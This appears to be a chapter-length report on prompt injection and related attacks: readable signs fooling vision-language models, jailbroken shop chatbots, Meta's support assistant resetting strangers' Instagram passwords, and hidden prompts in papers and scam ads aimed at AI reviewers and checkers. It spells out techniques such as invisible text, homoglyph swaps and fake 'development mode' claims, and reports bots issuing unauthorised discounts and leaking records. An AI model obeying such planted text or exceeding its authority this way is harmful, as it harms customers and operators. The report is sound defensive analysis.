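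The signs also resemble stickers in that their appearance affects whether they work. DriveLM correctly ignored a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on when the same word appeared in slightly different colours. In the roof task with GPT-4o, well-chosen phrases in plain colours worked 25.5% of the time, and the best colours raised this to 72.8%. Good colours with poorly chosen words worked only 6.3% of the time, so the meaning mattered more than the appearance. An ordinary adversarial patch covering 5.5% of the picture worked 10% of the time on the roof task, and one covering 64% worked 40% of the time. That test used a different model, LLaVA, so the comparison is only rough.

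An attacker on the street is unlikely to know a robot's system prompt or what its user has asked for. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, assumed that the attacker knows neither and has only public information such as the system's name. In a small trial, they told four models that their name was Nova and asked them to count the traffic lights in a picture. Text in the picture that addressed Nova made all four answer "No" instead. None followed the same text when it addressed Bob, and two followed it when it addressed nobody.

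Ling and colleagues then tested ten models in simulated streets and buildings, with the text on ordinary objects such as a paper bag. The attack worked more than 70% of the time in most combinations of model and task. In physical tests with a camera on a ground vehicle, it worked 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. But they counted any answer containing the attacker's word as a success, which could include answers that merely quoted the text. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better.

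The attack depends on whether the model can read the text. In the simulated city, it worked on GPT-4o 84% of the time when the object carrying the text filled 5% of the picture, but only 8% of the time when it filled 3%. Volunteers also found the smaller text hard to read. The attack worked least often on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 16% to 35%, and Ling and colleagues suspect this was because the model is worse at reading text in pictures. If they are right, better vision makes a model easier to attack with readable signs, whereas one would expect it to make a model harder to attack with stickers.

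None of this was a test of a commercial car. Ling and colleagues note that vision-language models mostly have supporting roles in driving, because they can't yet respond quickly enough for safety-critical control. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) considers another possible target, robots that handle objects.

### One attack on many copies

Copies of a model calculate the same scores when they receive exactly the same input, so an attack will tend to work on nearly all of them or on almost none. By contrast, a forged letter that fools one clerk in ten will fool about 100 of the 1,000 clerks who receive it. An attacker with access to one copy of a model can test an attack on it before using it on a victim. The premise about copies therefore holds for both classifiers and language models.

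Copies rarely receive exactly the same input. Cars see a sign from different angles, and assistants have different system prompts, users and tools. An injection that names a payment tool won't work on an assistant that doesn't have one. The experiment with Nova and Bob shows how much a single detail of the prompt can matter. Still, giving an assistant a secret name would be a weak defence, because two of the four models followed text that named nobody.

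An attack that works on one model can also work on another. Readable text has an advantage over a meaningless pattern, which has to exploit a quirk that both models share, because all the models in these studies had learned to read English. GPT-4o also obeyed signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. Developers can reduce this kind of transfer by training on known attacks. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks transferred from a public injection contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

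Identical copies also help the defender, because a developer can repair all of them with one update. No employer can correct 1,000 clerks that way.

### Which lessons carry over

Zou and colleagues wrote that after a decade of work on image models, the best defences were almost never used because they took too much computing power, made the models less accurate on ordinary pictures, and stopped only a narrowly defined kind of attack. Patches for language models have often been similarly narrow, and many defences that stopped fixed attacks have failed against adaptive ones. So the premise about patches has held, at least so far.

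The reasons for failure differ, though. A defender of an image classifier can define the permitted change, such as a patch up to a certain size, and try to prove that no such change will alter the label. Burbano and colleagues think such proofs might extend to readable signs, because a sign also covers a limited part of the picture. An injected email has no clean original to compare it with, and the attacker can write the whole message at any length, so it's hard to say what a proof would cover.

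The defender also can't solve the problem by checking who gives an instruction. Burbano and colleagues point out that a home device could accept commands only from members of the household, but a car on a public road has to obey strangers, such as a construction worker with a hand-held sign. They conclude that a robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission. Human drivers make the same kind of judgment about a suspicious detour sign, and sometimes get it wrong.

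Stickers and prompt injection both arrive through an open channel and exploit weaknesses that copies of a model share, and patches have a poor record against both. These similarities are enough to justify borrowing the methods of sticker research. Anyone testing a defence against injection should let the attacker adapt to it, and should measure what the whole system does as well as what the model outputs. The low cost of an attack is a better reason to worry about injection than about stickers, since many stickers failed on real cars. The premise about models and people does not justify borrowing the remedy for stickers, which is to make the model see as people do. To guard against injection, an operator has to limit what the model can do for someone who has no right to ask, and little in the sticker experiments helps with setting those permissions.

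## What strangers have got public chatbots to do

How much a stranger can gain from a public chatbot depends mostly on what its operator lets it do. Some chatbots can only write replies, while others can look up customers' records, send email or change who controls an account. People have misused every kind, often with equally simple messages, and the results range from an embarrassing screenshot to thousands of stolen accounts.

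### Words only

Remoteli.io, a site about remote work, ran a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to people who mentioned the subject. In September 2022, days after Goodside posted his translation examples, Twitter users noticed that the bot also followed instructions in their posts. Among other things, they got it to claim responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

In January 2024, a customer who couldn't get any help with a missing parcel asked the parcel company DPD's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad DPD was. The chatbot did both. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

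Neither bot could do anything except write, so the companies lost some dignity and little else.

### Free use of somebody else's model

A shop's chatbot is often a general-purpose language model with a system prompt that restricts it to the shop's business. Anyone who gets around the restriction can use the model for other tasks at the shop's expense.

Between late 2025 and early 2026, Reddit users got past the restrictions on Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, and used it at Amazon's expense for questions that had nothing to do with shopping, according to Fast Company. They worked out that Rufus ran on Anthropic's Claude model, and claimed that Amazon was relying on a simple keyword filter to keep it on topic. Researchers got more worrying answers. In one jailbreak, Rufus refused to help find a basic item of clothing but listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals.

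Brejlová's *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* reports that the security researcher Chema Alonso demonstrated in Prague how to get a comics website's chatbot to write computer code. The chatbot refused a plain request but complied when he tied the request to a question about comics. Alonso also described how someone could connect such a bot to other software and offer its answers to other people.

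That could make the misuse expensive. Suppose each answer costs the shop one cent. A visitor who asks for homework help costs it almost nothing, but a program that sends one question per second costs it $864 a day (86,400 × $0.01).

Two famous examples from 2026 are probably false. Posts with an image that appeared to show McDonald's support bot debugging code spread widely, suggesting that people no longer needed to pay for Claude. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots were believed to be fake. About a month earlier, people had made nearly the same claim about Chipotle's bot, Pepper. Chipotle's communications manager called that post "Photoshopped" and said that Pepper doesn't use generative AI and can't write code.

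Chipotle's denial is stronger than McDonald's because a named person made a specific claim that others could check. The McDonald's denial comes from an anonymous source, and both companies have an interest in avoiding embarrassment. But the evidence against the denials is also thin. The Instagram posts about McDonald's all used the same image, so the thousands of shares weren't additional evidence.

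### Promises

In late 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told the site's ChatGPT-powered sales bot to agree with everything the visitor wrote. This direct injection got the bot to agree to sell a $76,000 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The bot could not complete a sale, and the dealer kept the Tahoe.

The owner of a small British online shop described a more expensive case on Reddit in 2026. The shop's chatbot had answered customers' questions for more than six months without trouble, according to the Russian news site Championat. Then a customer spent an hour getting it to demonstrate its arithmetic, moving on to percentage discounts on an imaginary order, and acting impressed. The bot produced a code for 25% off and later raised the offer to 80%.

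The customer placed an order for about £8,000 and expected to pay a fifth of that, or £1,600. The owner wrote in the post, which SureBright quotes, that he feared "losing thousands on my material costs alone". He asked the customer to cancel, the customer threatened to go to court, and the owner then cancelled the order by hand.

A language model can easily produce a string that looks like a coupon code, because it only has to continue the text plausibly. This code had never existed in the shop's system, so a checkout program would not have found it. The customer could get the discount only if the owner, or a court, honoured it. The account comes from one anonymous post, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

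It is hard to say whether the customer was attacking the bot or haggling with it. He apparently never told it to drop its instructions, but he steered it into offering discounts when its owner had set it up only to answer questions.

### When a firm answers for its bot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promises did not involve an attack. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the website said customers could not apply after booking, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

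Moffatt won a small-claims case against Air Canada in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means failing to take reasonable care that what a seller tells its customers is accurate. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha explain the reasoning in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading but suggested that the bot was, in effect, a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and treated the chatbot as part of the website. A customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

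The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, less than the C$880.36 he had claimed. It aimed to put him where he would have been if the chatbot had not misled him.

A trickster would recover little under that way of calculating damages. Moffatt believed the answer and bought tickets because of it, while the visitor in Watsonville had spent nothing and could hardly have taken a one-dollar Tahoe for a serious offer. To get the car, the visitor would have needed to show a binding contract.

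The British customer has a slightly better argument, because he did place an order. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, notes that the bot had no actual authority to give discounts. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, however, a firm can be bound by someone it never authorised if its own conduct gave the customer good reason to believe that the authority existed. But this customer spent an hour coaxing the bot from no discount to 80%, which suggests he knew it was not applying an ordinary shop policy.

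A chatbot's lack of authority doesn't always protect the firm, however. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a reply that doesn't change a contract may still mislead a customer, and that much depends on what the firm has invited people to rely on. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, describes a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer because it was too good. A customer who gets an offer like that by asking an ordinary question, without trying to trick the chatbot, is in a position much closer to Moffatt's.

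Moffatt's case is a small-claims decision, and courts elsewhere need not follow it, but it shows that a firm can't count on escaping responsibility by blaming the software. A firm that wants to disown a chatbot's promise will have to argue that the customer couldn't reasonably have believed it.

### Other people's records

If a firm's chatbot can look things up, a stranger may be able to use it to harm the firm's customers. In August 2025, a researcher named Sharbat demonstrated this on a customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and modelled on one that the consultancy McKinsey uses. He sent the agent a series of emails containing instructions, and it emailed him the contents of a customer database without anyone at the receiving end having to click on anything.

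Mitchell (2025) reports in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* that Microsoft patched the problem. The agent was modelled on McKinsey's, so the demonstration doesn't show that anyone took McKinsey's own records. The security site mbgsec (2025) quotes Sharbat's explanation that developers often filter an agent's inputs and outputs, but "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools".

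In December 2025, the security firm Pen Test Partners published several flaws in the public chatbot of Eurostar, the cross-Channel rail company. They included prompt injection and a way around the bot's safety filters, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. The software also failed to verify chat IDs, the labels that identify conversations, which is an old kind of web flaw unrelated to language models. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Eurostar later acknowledged that it had overlooked the firm's first report and said it had dealt with some of the problems.

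### Emails sent for strangers

A support bot that sends email lets strangers send messages from a trusted address. Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher, spent a few weekends in 2026 looking for such weaknesses and earned more than $50,000 in bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes what he found.

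Many chatbots offer to email the customer a transcript of the conversation. De Ceukelaire used this feature to get one bot to send a phishing message to somebody else. The message came from the company's real support address, so the usual advice to check the sender would not have helped the recipient.

Other bots accept requests by email and identify the customer by the sender's address, which an outsider can forge. Some could change a customer's profile or disclose billing statements. De Ceukelaire found that he could sometimes make such a request in a customer's name and receive the reply himself.

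He also used indirect routes. One company's bot drew its answers from the company's website, including a forum where anybody could post. The bot cited a forum comment to customers as a source for a discount that didn't exist. In another attack, an agent that monitored a company's support inbox passed on a login code that a different service had emailed there.

These findings show that such flaws exist in real products, but not how common they are. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't name most of the companies or say how many bots resisted, and bounty hunters tend to publish their successes.

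In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) points out that even a chatbot immune to prompt injection can be misused if its email function sends messages without checking who asked for them. Most of De Ceukelaire's attacks on email bots rely on this missing check and add only a simple instruction.

### The Instagram takeovers

Instagram's support assistant had far more authority than any of these bots because it could start the process that decides who controls an account. Meta announced the assistant in December 2025 as a faster way for locked-out people to recover their accounts, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. In March 2026, Meta extended AI support, including password resets, to all Facebook and Instagram accounts.

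Meta had a good reason for doing so, since people who lose an Instagram account have long had trouble reaching anyone who can help. Meta says its automated agents contributed to a 30% rise last year in the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts.

The takeovers used the same process. Krebs on Security (2026) and The Indian Express (2026) reconstruct the steps from videos that hackers posted on the messaging service Telegram:

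1. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the account's owner.
2. The attacker started a password reset for the owner's username and opened a chat with the assistant.
3. The attacker asked it to link the account to a new email address, which was the attacker's own.
4. The system sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker entered the code in the chat.
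5. The assistant offered a password reset. The attacker set a new password and logged in.

The code in the fourth step proved only that the attacker could read the attacker's own mail, and none of the steps required access to the owner's mailbox. Meta describes the last part slightly differently, with a reset link sent to the new address, but the same address check is missing in both versions.

Hackers posted political messages from the dormant account of the Obama White House and from the account of a senior official in the US Space Force. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) also names the home-security company SimpliSafe as a victim. People who had lost their accounts told 404 Media that they couldn't reach a human being about the problem (*Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*).

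The attacks ran for 44 days, from April 17 to May 31, according to the dates Meta gave the state of Maine. Isaac and Tan write that hackers discovered the flaw in May, but that can't be right if the first takeovers were in April. Some people may have known about the flaw earlier, since The Decoder cites a security blog that traced talk of the method on Telegram to late March.

### 20,225 accounts or 34,000

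Meta's notice to Maine, the best source for the number of victims, lists 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine (Office of the Maine Attorney General, *Data Breach Notices*, 2026). That averages about 460 accounts a day, though the pace probably rose at the end of May, when instructions were circulating widely.

Meta counted a person if someone had reset the password through the support tool, the account had no second-factor login, and an unauthorised person had probably got in. Meta's letter to Nebraska, which uses these conditions for 37 residents there, calls its number an upper bound because some of the people who got in may have been the real owners. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* applies the same caution to the national total. Several reports, including the one by this week in security, wrote "at least 20,225", which wrongly presents Meta's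 upper bound as a minimum.

The larger figure comes from internal Meta documents that Isaac and Tan saw. According to them, the flaw affected roughly 34,000 accounts, and hackers breached 20,000 of those and took over and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The 20,000 breached accounts are almost certainly the 20,225 in the notice. Headlines that describe 34,000 hacked or exposed accounts overstate the damage.

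That leaves about 14,000 accounts that the flaw affected but hackers did not breach. The most likely explanation is that attackers reset the passwords but were stopped by a second login check. If so, this check protected about four in ten of the accounts they tried. Isaac and Tan don't explain the difference, though, and some attackers may have failed to finish the process.

Meta doesn't know what the intruders looked at. They could have read private messages, dates of birth, contact details and anything in linked services.

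### The protection that held

Early reports claimed that the attack got around two-factor authentication, which requires another proof besides the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. Engadget relayed the claim from security researchers, and the title of The CyberSec Guru's *The Meta AI exploit* includes it.

Meta contradicts them in its letter, writing that an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The hackers who released the video also admitted that their method failed on every account with this protection, according to Krebs on Security. Their agreement is good evidence, because Meta had a reason to play down the flaw and the hackers had a reason to boast about it.

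The early reports may have confused two safeguards. In some cases Meta's system asked for a video selfie, and attackers reportedly used AI video tools to fake one from the victim's public photographs. A fake selfie would get past the identity check during recovery, but it would not produce a code from the owner's phone.

The second factor probably worked because it didn't depend on the recovery conversation. The assistant could help a stranger get a new password, but the login program still required the code.

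### Meta's remedy

Meta says it disabled the support tool, and with it the faulty code, on the day it discovered the attacks. It cancelled every reset link from the faulty route, locked the accounts that might have been affected until someone passed a security check, and told their owners to set new passwords. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review account recovery on its other services.

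Meta's internal decision was narrower than the letter might suggest. Isaac and Tan quote documents in which Meta agreed to "leave all products on" and pause a single experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram passwords. In the same month, Meta introduced a chatbot that other businesses can use to complete transactions with their customers. Keeping the other products running is defensible if the fault was confined to one piece of code, but Meta was still reviewing similar recovery systems.

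### Whether it was prompt injection

The Indian Express and The Decoder called the takeovers a prompt injection attack, while Meta's spokesperson blamed "internal back-end checks". Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection.

One way to test the label is to imagine replacing the assistant with a web form that asks for a username and an email address. If the program behind the form sends a reset link to any address entered, a stranger can steal accounts just as easily, so the attack doesn't depend on having a language model or confusing one.

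The result is the same with the opposite replacement, an assistant that always keeps track of who wrote which words and follows its operator's instructions perfectly. It would correctly identify the request as coming from the person in the chat, but that wouldn't show whether the person owned the account. A real owner who had lost access to her old mailbox would make the same request in the same words.

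The takeovers still count as direct injection under a broad definition, because the assistant carried out strangers' requests against Meta's wishes. But the label is misleading because it suggests that the attackers overrode the assistant's instructions. In the reported videos, they made an ordinary request and lied about who they were.

Meta's account deserves some suspicion, because a bug in one piece of code is much less embarrassing than a weakness in every chatbot, particularly for a company that sells chatbots. Meta's letter also doesn't include the assistant's instructions. If the assistant was instructed to accept only addresses already on the account, it didn't follow its instructions, and the case for calling this prompt injection would be much stronger.

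The Decoder mentions another method that would fit the label better. According to The CyberSec Guru, attackers were persuading Meta's AI on Facebook to switch into a supposed development mode, then giving it false evidence that an account had been hacked. That attack would depend on the model accepting that its usual rules no longer applied. But the claim comes from one blog, and Meta has not confirmed it.

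### The confused deputy

SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High-Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers* calls the assistant a confused deputy. That term describes the failure more precisely than "prompt injection" because the assistant used its own authority on behalf of people who lacked it.

The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term "confused deputy" in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users choose a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file in the protected folder, and the compiler wrote over the company's billing records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and nothing checked whose permission it was using.

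The mistake is easy to write down. Let *B* be the set of actions that the deputy may take, and *U* the set that the person asking may take. A confused deputy carries out any requested action in *B*. A safe one carries out only the actions in both sets:

allowed = B ∩ U

Instagram's assistant could start a reset for any account, so *B* included every account. A stranger's *U* should have included only the stranger's own account. Dan (2026) makes the same point informally in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, saying that a support bot should have the access level of the human talking to it.

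### Where the check belongs

An operator could put this rule in the system prompt by telling the model to send reset links only to addresses on file. The model would usually comply, but strangers could try to get it to break the rule with every message they sent.

It is safer to put the rule in the program that runs the tool. When the model requests a reset link, the program receives an account name and an email address, and it refuses the request if that address isn't already on the account. The program never reads the conversation, so flattery, false credentials and fake development modes have no effect on it. Parameterised queries give a database the same advantage.

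The program must also get the requester's identity from a source an attacker can't control, such as a login session. An attacker can fake a name typed in a chat or the sender's address on an email, as De Ceukelaire's attacks on email bots show.

Moving the check into ordinary code doesn't guarantee that it works. Meta's check was supposed to be in ordinary code, and a bug let every wrong address through. In one of De Ceukelaire's attacks, he logged in as himself and still received another customer's data, because two programs read the same email address differently. But engineers know how to find and fix such bugs. They can test the reset program with a thousand wrong addresses and require it to refuse every one. No list of test messages will show that a chatbot can't be persuaded.

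The rule is hard to apply to account recovery, because a support bot with only the access of the person talking to it could do nothing for someone who was locked out. The Decoder suggests requiring a confirmation from the original email address or from a device that the owner has already verified. Either would have stopped the Instagram thieves. But an owner who had lost both her old mailbox and her phone couldn't provide either confirmation, and would need a slower process based on other evidence.

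## Automated classifiers and judges whose verdict takes effect at once

A spam filter can only send a message to the inbox or the junk folder, not reset a password or email a customer database to a stranger, but it does so before anyone has looked at the message. Malware scanners and some advertisement checkers work the same way, with one piece of software reaching a verdict and another acting on it.

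These systems are unusually attractive targets because the person they judge writes the input. A spammer chooses every word that the filter reads and earns money when the filter gets it wrong, whereas a driver doesn't make the stop signs she passes. The spammer can also send test messages to his own inbox, see which ones get through, and revise them and try again. A job applicant gets fewer attempts, but she also writes the document on which she is judged.

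How an attacker cheats depends on the type of judge. A trained classifier adds up an item's features, so the attacker can add irrelevant features that push the total in their favor. If a language model judges the item, the attacker can write an instruction into the item.

### Padding the score

A simple spam filter is a linear classifier with a weight for each word instead of each pixel. Suppose a total above zero means spam, a pitch for counterfeit pills scores +6, and everyday words such as "meeting" and "regards" score −0.2 each. Adding 31 of those words lowers the total to −0.2, so the message goes to the inbox with its pitch intact. In the early 2000s, spammers pasted passages of ordinary prose under their advertisements for this reason. Academic work on such attacks also predates the stop-sign stickers, and Wiyatno and colleagues mention an early case study of the SpamBayes spam filter.

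A sticker can't cover a whole road sign, or drivers would stop recognising it, but a spammer can add as much text as he likes below the part that anyone reads. A malware author has even more freedom, because he can append unused data to a program file without changing the damage the program does.

In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber got malicious files past Cylance's antivirus product, which relied on a trained model instead of a list of known threats. They found that the model was biased in favour of a particular video game. When they appended text strings from the game's program file to malicious files, the product rated most of those files as safe. Cylance denied that the trick was a universal bypass and changed its software.

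In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed colourful patterns on spectacle frames to fool face-recognition models. They had full access to the models when they calculated the patterns. Wearers could avoid recognition or make a model identify them as a specific other person, while a human guard would have seen only someone in brightly patterned glasses. The researchers photographed the wearers under controlled conditions, so the results don't show that someone could get through an airport gate this way.

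Both results are old, and they are weak evidence of how often the same tricks would work on today's products. Antivirus companies now commonly combine a model's score with other checks, such as running a suspicious file in isolation and watching what it does, a check that padding does not affect. Making the model itself resistant has proved harder. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a group of image-classifier defences that a leading conference accepted in 2018. Other researchers soon showed that these defences hid the gradient from attackers without removing the weakness.

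A larger change is that people now hand whole documents to language models and ask for a judgment.

### An instruction to the judge

Padding has to outweigh an item's faults, so a worse item needs more of it, but a one-sentence instruction can decide the verdict however bad the item is.

Scientific papers are the best-studied example. In machine learning, conferences fill much of the role that journals have in other sciences, and they are short of reviewers. One of the largest, NeurIPS, received over 21,000 papers in 2025. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in *Nature* in which more than half of researchers said they used AI tools for peer review, often against the rules.

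In July 2025, news spread that 18 manuscripts on a public preprint site contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The instructions were one to three sentences long, in white or tiny type, according to a press report quoted in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (Schneier, 2025). They typically asked for a positive review with no criticism. One author planned to withdraw their paper, while another defended the hidden text as a test of whether reviewers were following the rules.

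Some of these papers had been accepted at leading conferences, but that doesn't show that the hidden text helped. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) hid one of the real prompts in two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o to review each of them five times. One paper's average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, and the other's stayed at 8. The reviews still listed weaknesses, despite the prompt's instruction not to. The test was very small, and the ratings had little room to rise because GPT-4o already rated both papers highly without the prompt. The researchers then wrote stronger prompts, with tags designed to draw the model's attention, and these generally worked on a set of 26 rejected papers.

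In a larger test, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also found a modest effect. Adding a simple instruction to 1,441 papers raised the average rating by about 0.35, to 7.21.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found much larger effects in 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, another large conference. He had ten models review each paper three times: unaltered, with a sentence praising it, and with a sentence condemning it. GPT-5-mini gave an accepting rating to 54% of the unaltered papers, all of those with the praise, and none of those with the condemnation.

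Several other models accepted over 90% of the papers even without a planted sentence, so authors had little to gain from cheating with them. Human reviewers' ratings were favourable 43% of the time, and the models' instructions included the conference's acceptance rate of under 25%. Three open models barely reacted to the planted sentence, but more than half of their ratings were not on the conference's scale. Keuper suggests that following instructions precisely may make a model easier to manipulate.

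He probably made the attack easier by putting the planted sentence at the very start of the user's message, directly before the text of the paper, because the model then had no way to tell whether the reviewer or the author had written it. This setup reasonably imitates a reviewer pasting in a paper's extracted text, but a system that labels the paper as an outside document might resist the attack better.

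### Which models obey

Li and colleagues compared 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences. They used an altered font to hide an instruction to give only a positive review. A file stores letters as numbers, and the font determines which shape appears for each number. The researchers changed that pairing so that the instruction appeared on the page as a harmless copyright notice.

The table covers papers that a model originally scored below 8 out of 10. It gives the share that the same model scored 8 or higher once the instruction was added.

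| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the Gemini models, but most of the difference is real. The ICLR scale jumps from 6 to 8, so a paper scored 6 can reach 8 in one step, and GPT-5.4 scores more harshly, so its papers may have needed a larger increase. Even so, GPT-5.4 raised its score by any amount for only 7% to 13% of these papers, compared with about 74% for Gemini-3-Flash. Model age alone doesn't explain the difference either, since Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite was the newest model in the test.

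Wording and position also mattered. With Gemini-3-Flash and the ICLR 2023 papers, moving the instruction to the end of the paper raised the success rate to 87.3%, while repeating it had no consistent effect. The researchers tried only this one method of hiding text and tested no defences.

Attackers can get better results by optimising their text than by using a fixed sentence. *SafeReview* (2026) reports that adversarial hidden prompts raised AI reviewers' average rating from 5.72 to 7.33, and raised one model's average by 4.26 points.

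An average can also hide large differences between papers. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) added manipulative text after the conclusions of 50 rejected papers and ran them through four automated review systems. They used a separate model to turn each written review into a score, and the average rise ranged from 0.70 to 2.42 points across the systems. Their own system had the smallest average rise, but its individual results varied enormously. It flagged the planted text in 8 of the 50 papers, usually as a serious ethical violation, which presumably lowered those papers' scores sharply. Many of the other papers must therefore have gained well over 0.70 points.

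The reviewer's prompt may matter as much as the one hidden in the manuscript. Lin describes an informal test in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) in which hidden prompts made no difference when he explicitly asked the model for critical comments.

### What the conferences did

ICML, a large machine-learning conference, declared in 2025 that hiding a prompt in a paper to obtain a favourable review was scientific misconduct, even though its reviewers weren't allowed to use language models for their reviews. The statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, compares this to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. ICLR adopted a similar rule for 2026. At least one conference may also have started scanning for hidden text, but the evidence is an unnamed author's account of a rejection, reposted by Philosophy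 News.

ICML then used the same trick on its reviewers. For 2026, it let them choose between a policy that banned language models and one that allowed limited help. The organisers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* how they caught reviewers who agreed to the ban and then broke it. For each paper, they drew two random phrases from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in any review. The chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer was very unlikely to write both by accident.

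The organisers found 795 reviews that broke the rule, about 1% of the total, written by 506 people. A person checked every flagged review, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden text. The conference then rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule.

This is much better evidence of what happens outside a laboratory than the 18 manuscripts are. Hundreds of reviewers gave a paper to a language model, the model followed an instruction hidden in the paper, and they submitted the resulting review with the planted phrases still there. In the organisers' earlier tests, success rates were above 80% for most models. But getting two odd phrases into a review is easier than reversing its verdict, and a reviewer is more likely to notice if a terrible paper gets a glowing report. The count also misses reviewers who used a model but rewrote its text or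 found the instruction, which was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

NeurIPS also planted hidden prompts to catch AI peer reviews, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who wrote that a trap "that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". The organisers replied that they couldn't discuss the details without making the method less effective.

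### Applicants and advertisers

Schneier calls the hidden text in papers an obvious extension of the hidden instructions that people put in résumés to trick automated sorting. The evidence on hiring is much weaker than the evidence on papers. Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a personal website with invisible text intended to make an AI recruiter label its owner "extremely qualified". Unit 42 doesn't report that any recruiter's software read the page, and it describes such "hire me" prompts as low-impact or anecdotal.

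In December 2025, Unit 42 reported its most elaborate example, a scam page for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI advertisement checker approve it. In some of the text, the scammer claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement. The scammer hid the text by shrinking it to nothing, placing it far off the screen or matching it to the background, and repeated the order to approve the advertisement in several languages.

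The scammer also targeted older software that filters pages by searching for suspicious phrases. He or she had put invisible characters inside words and swapped Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones, so that the filter would find no match but a language model could still understand the text. The page therefore contained attacks on both parts of any checker that combined a keyword filter with a language model.

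Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of an AI advertisement review in a heading of its report, but says in the text that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed checker. The report also puts moderation bypass at 9.5% of attackers' goals in the text but 5.5% in the chart. Other research gives some reason to doubt that most attempts succeed. In tests reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), language models complied with prompts from real web pages in at most 8% of cases, and that rate was for smaller models reading plain text.

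A scammer may not need a better rate than that, because sending another advertisement costs him almost nothing.

### Fifty in ten thousand

Take a filter that receives 10,000 items, each altered to get past it, and wrongly admits 1 in 200. It lets through 50. Now suppose that the operator allows ten tries per sender and that the tries are independent. The chance that a given sender gets at least one item through rises from 0.5% to

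1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

With 10,000 senders, about 490 succeed instead of 50, though the filter is as accurate as before. A sender who learns from rejections may have a better than 4.9% chance of success.

Limiting resubmissions therefore helps a great deal if the operator can tell who is resubmitting. A conference mostly can, because papers have named authors and deadlines come only a few times a year. Some advertisers open a new account after each refusal, so an advertising platform's limit is only as effective as its checks on new accounts. A strict limit also hurts honest senders whom the filter has wrongly rejected.

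Those honest senders need a way to appeal to a person. But appeals won't catch the 50 bad items, because their senders have no reason to contest an acceptance. Someone else has to complain, and that person may never learn that they were harmed. A customer who pays for useless glasses will notice, but an author whose paper lost its place to a manipulated one will probably blame bad luck.

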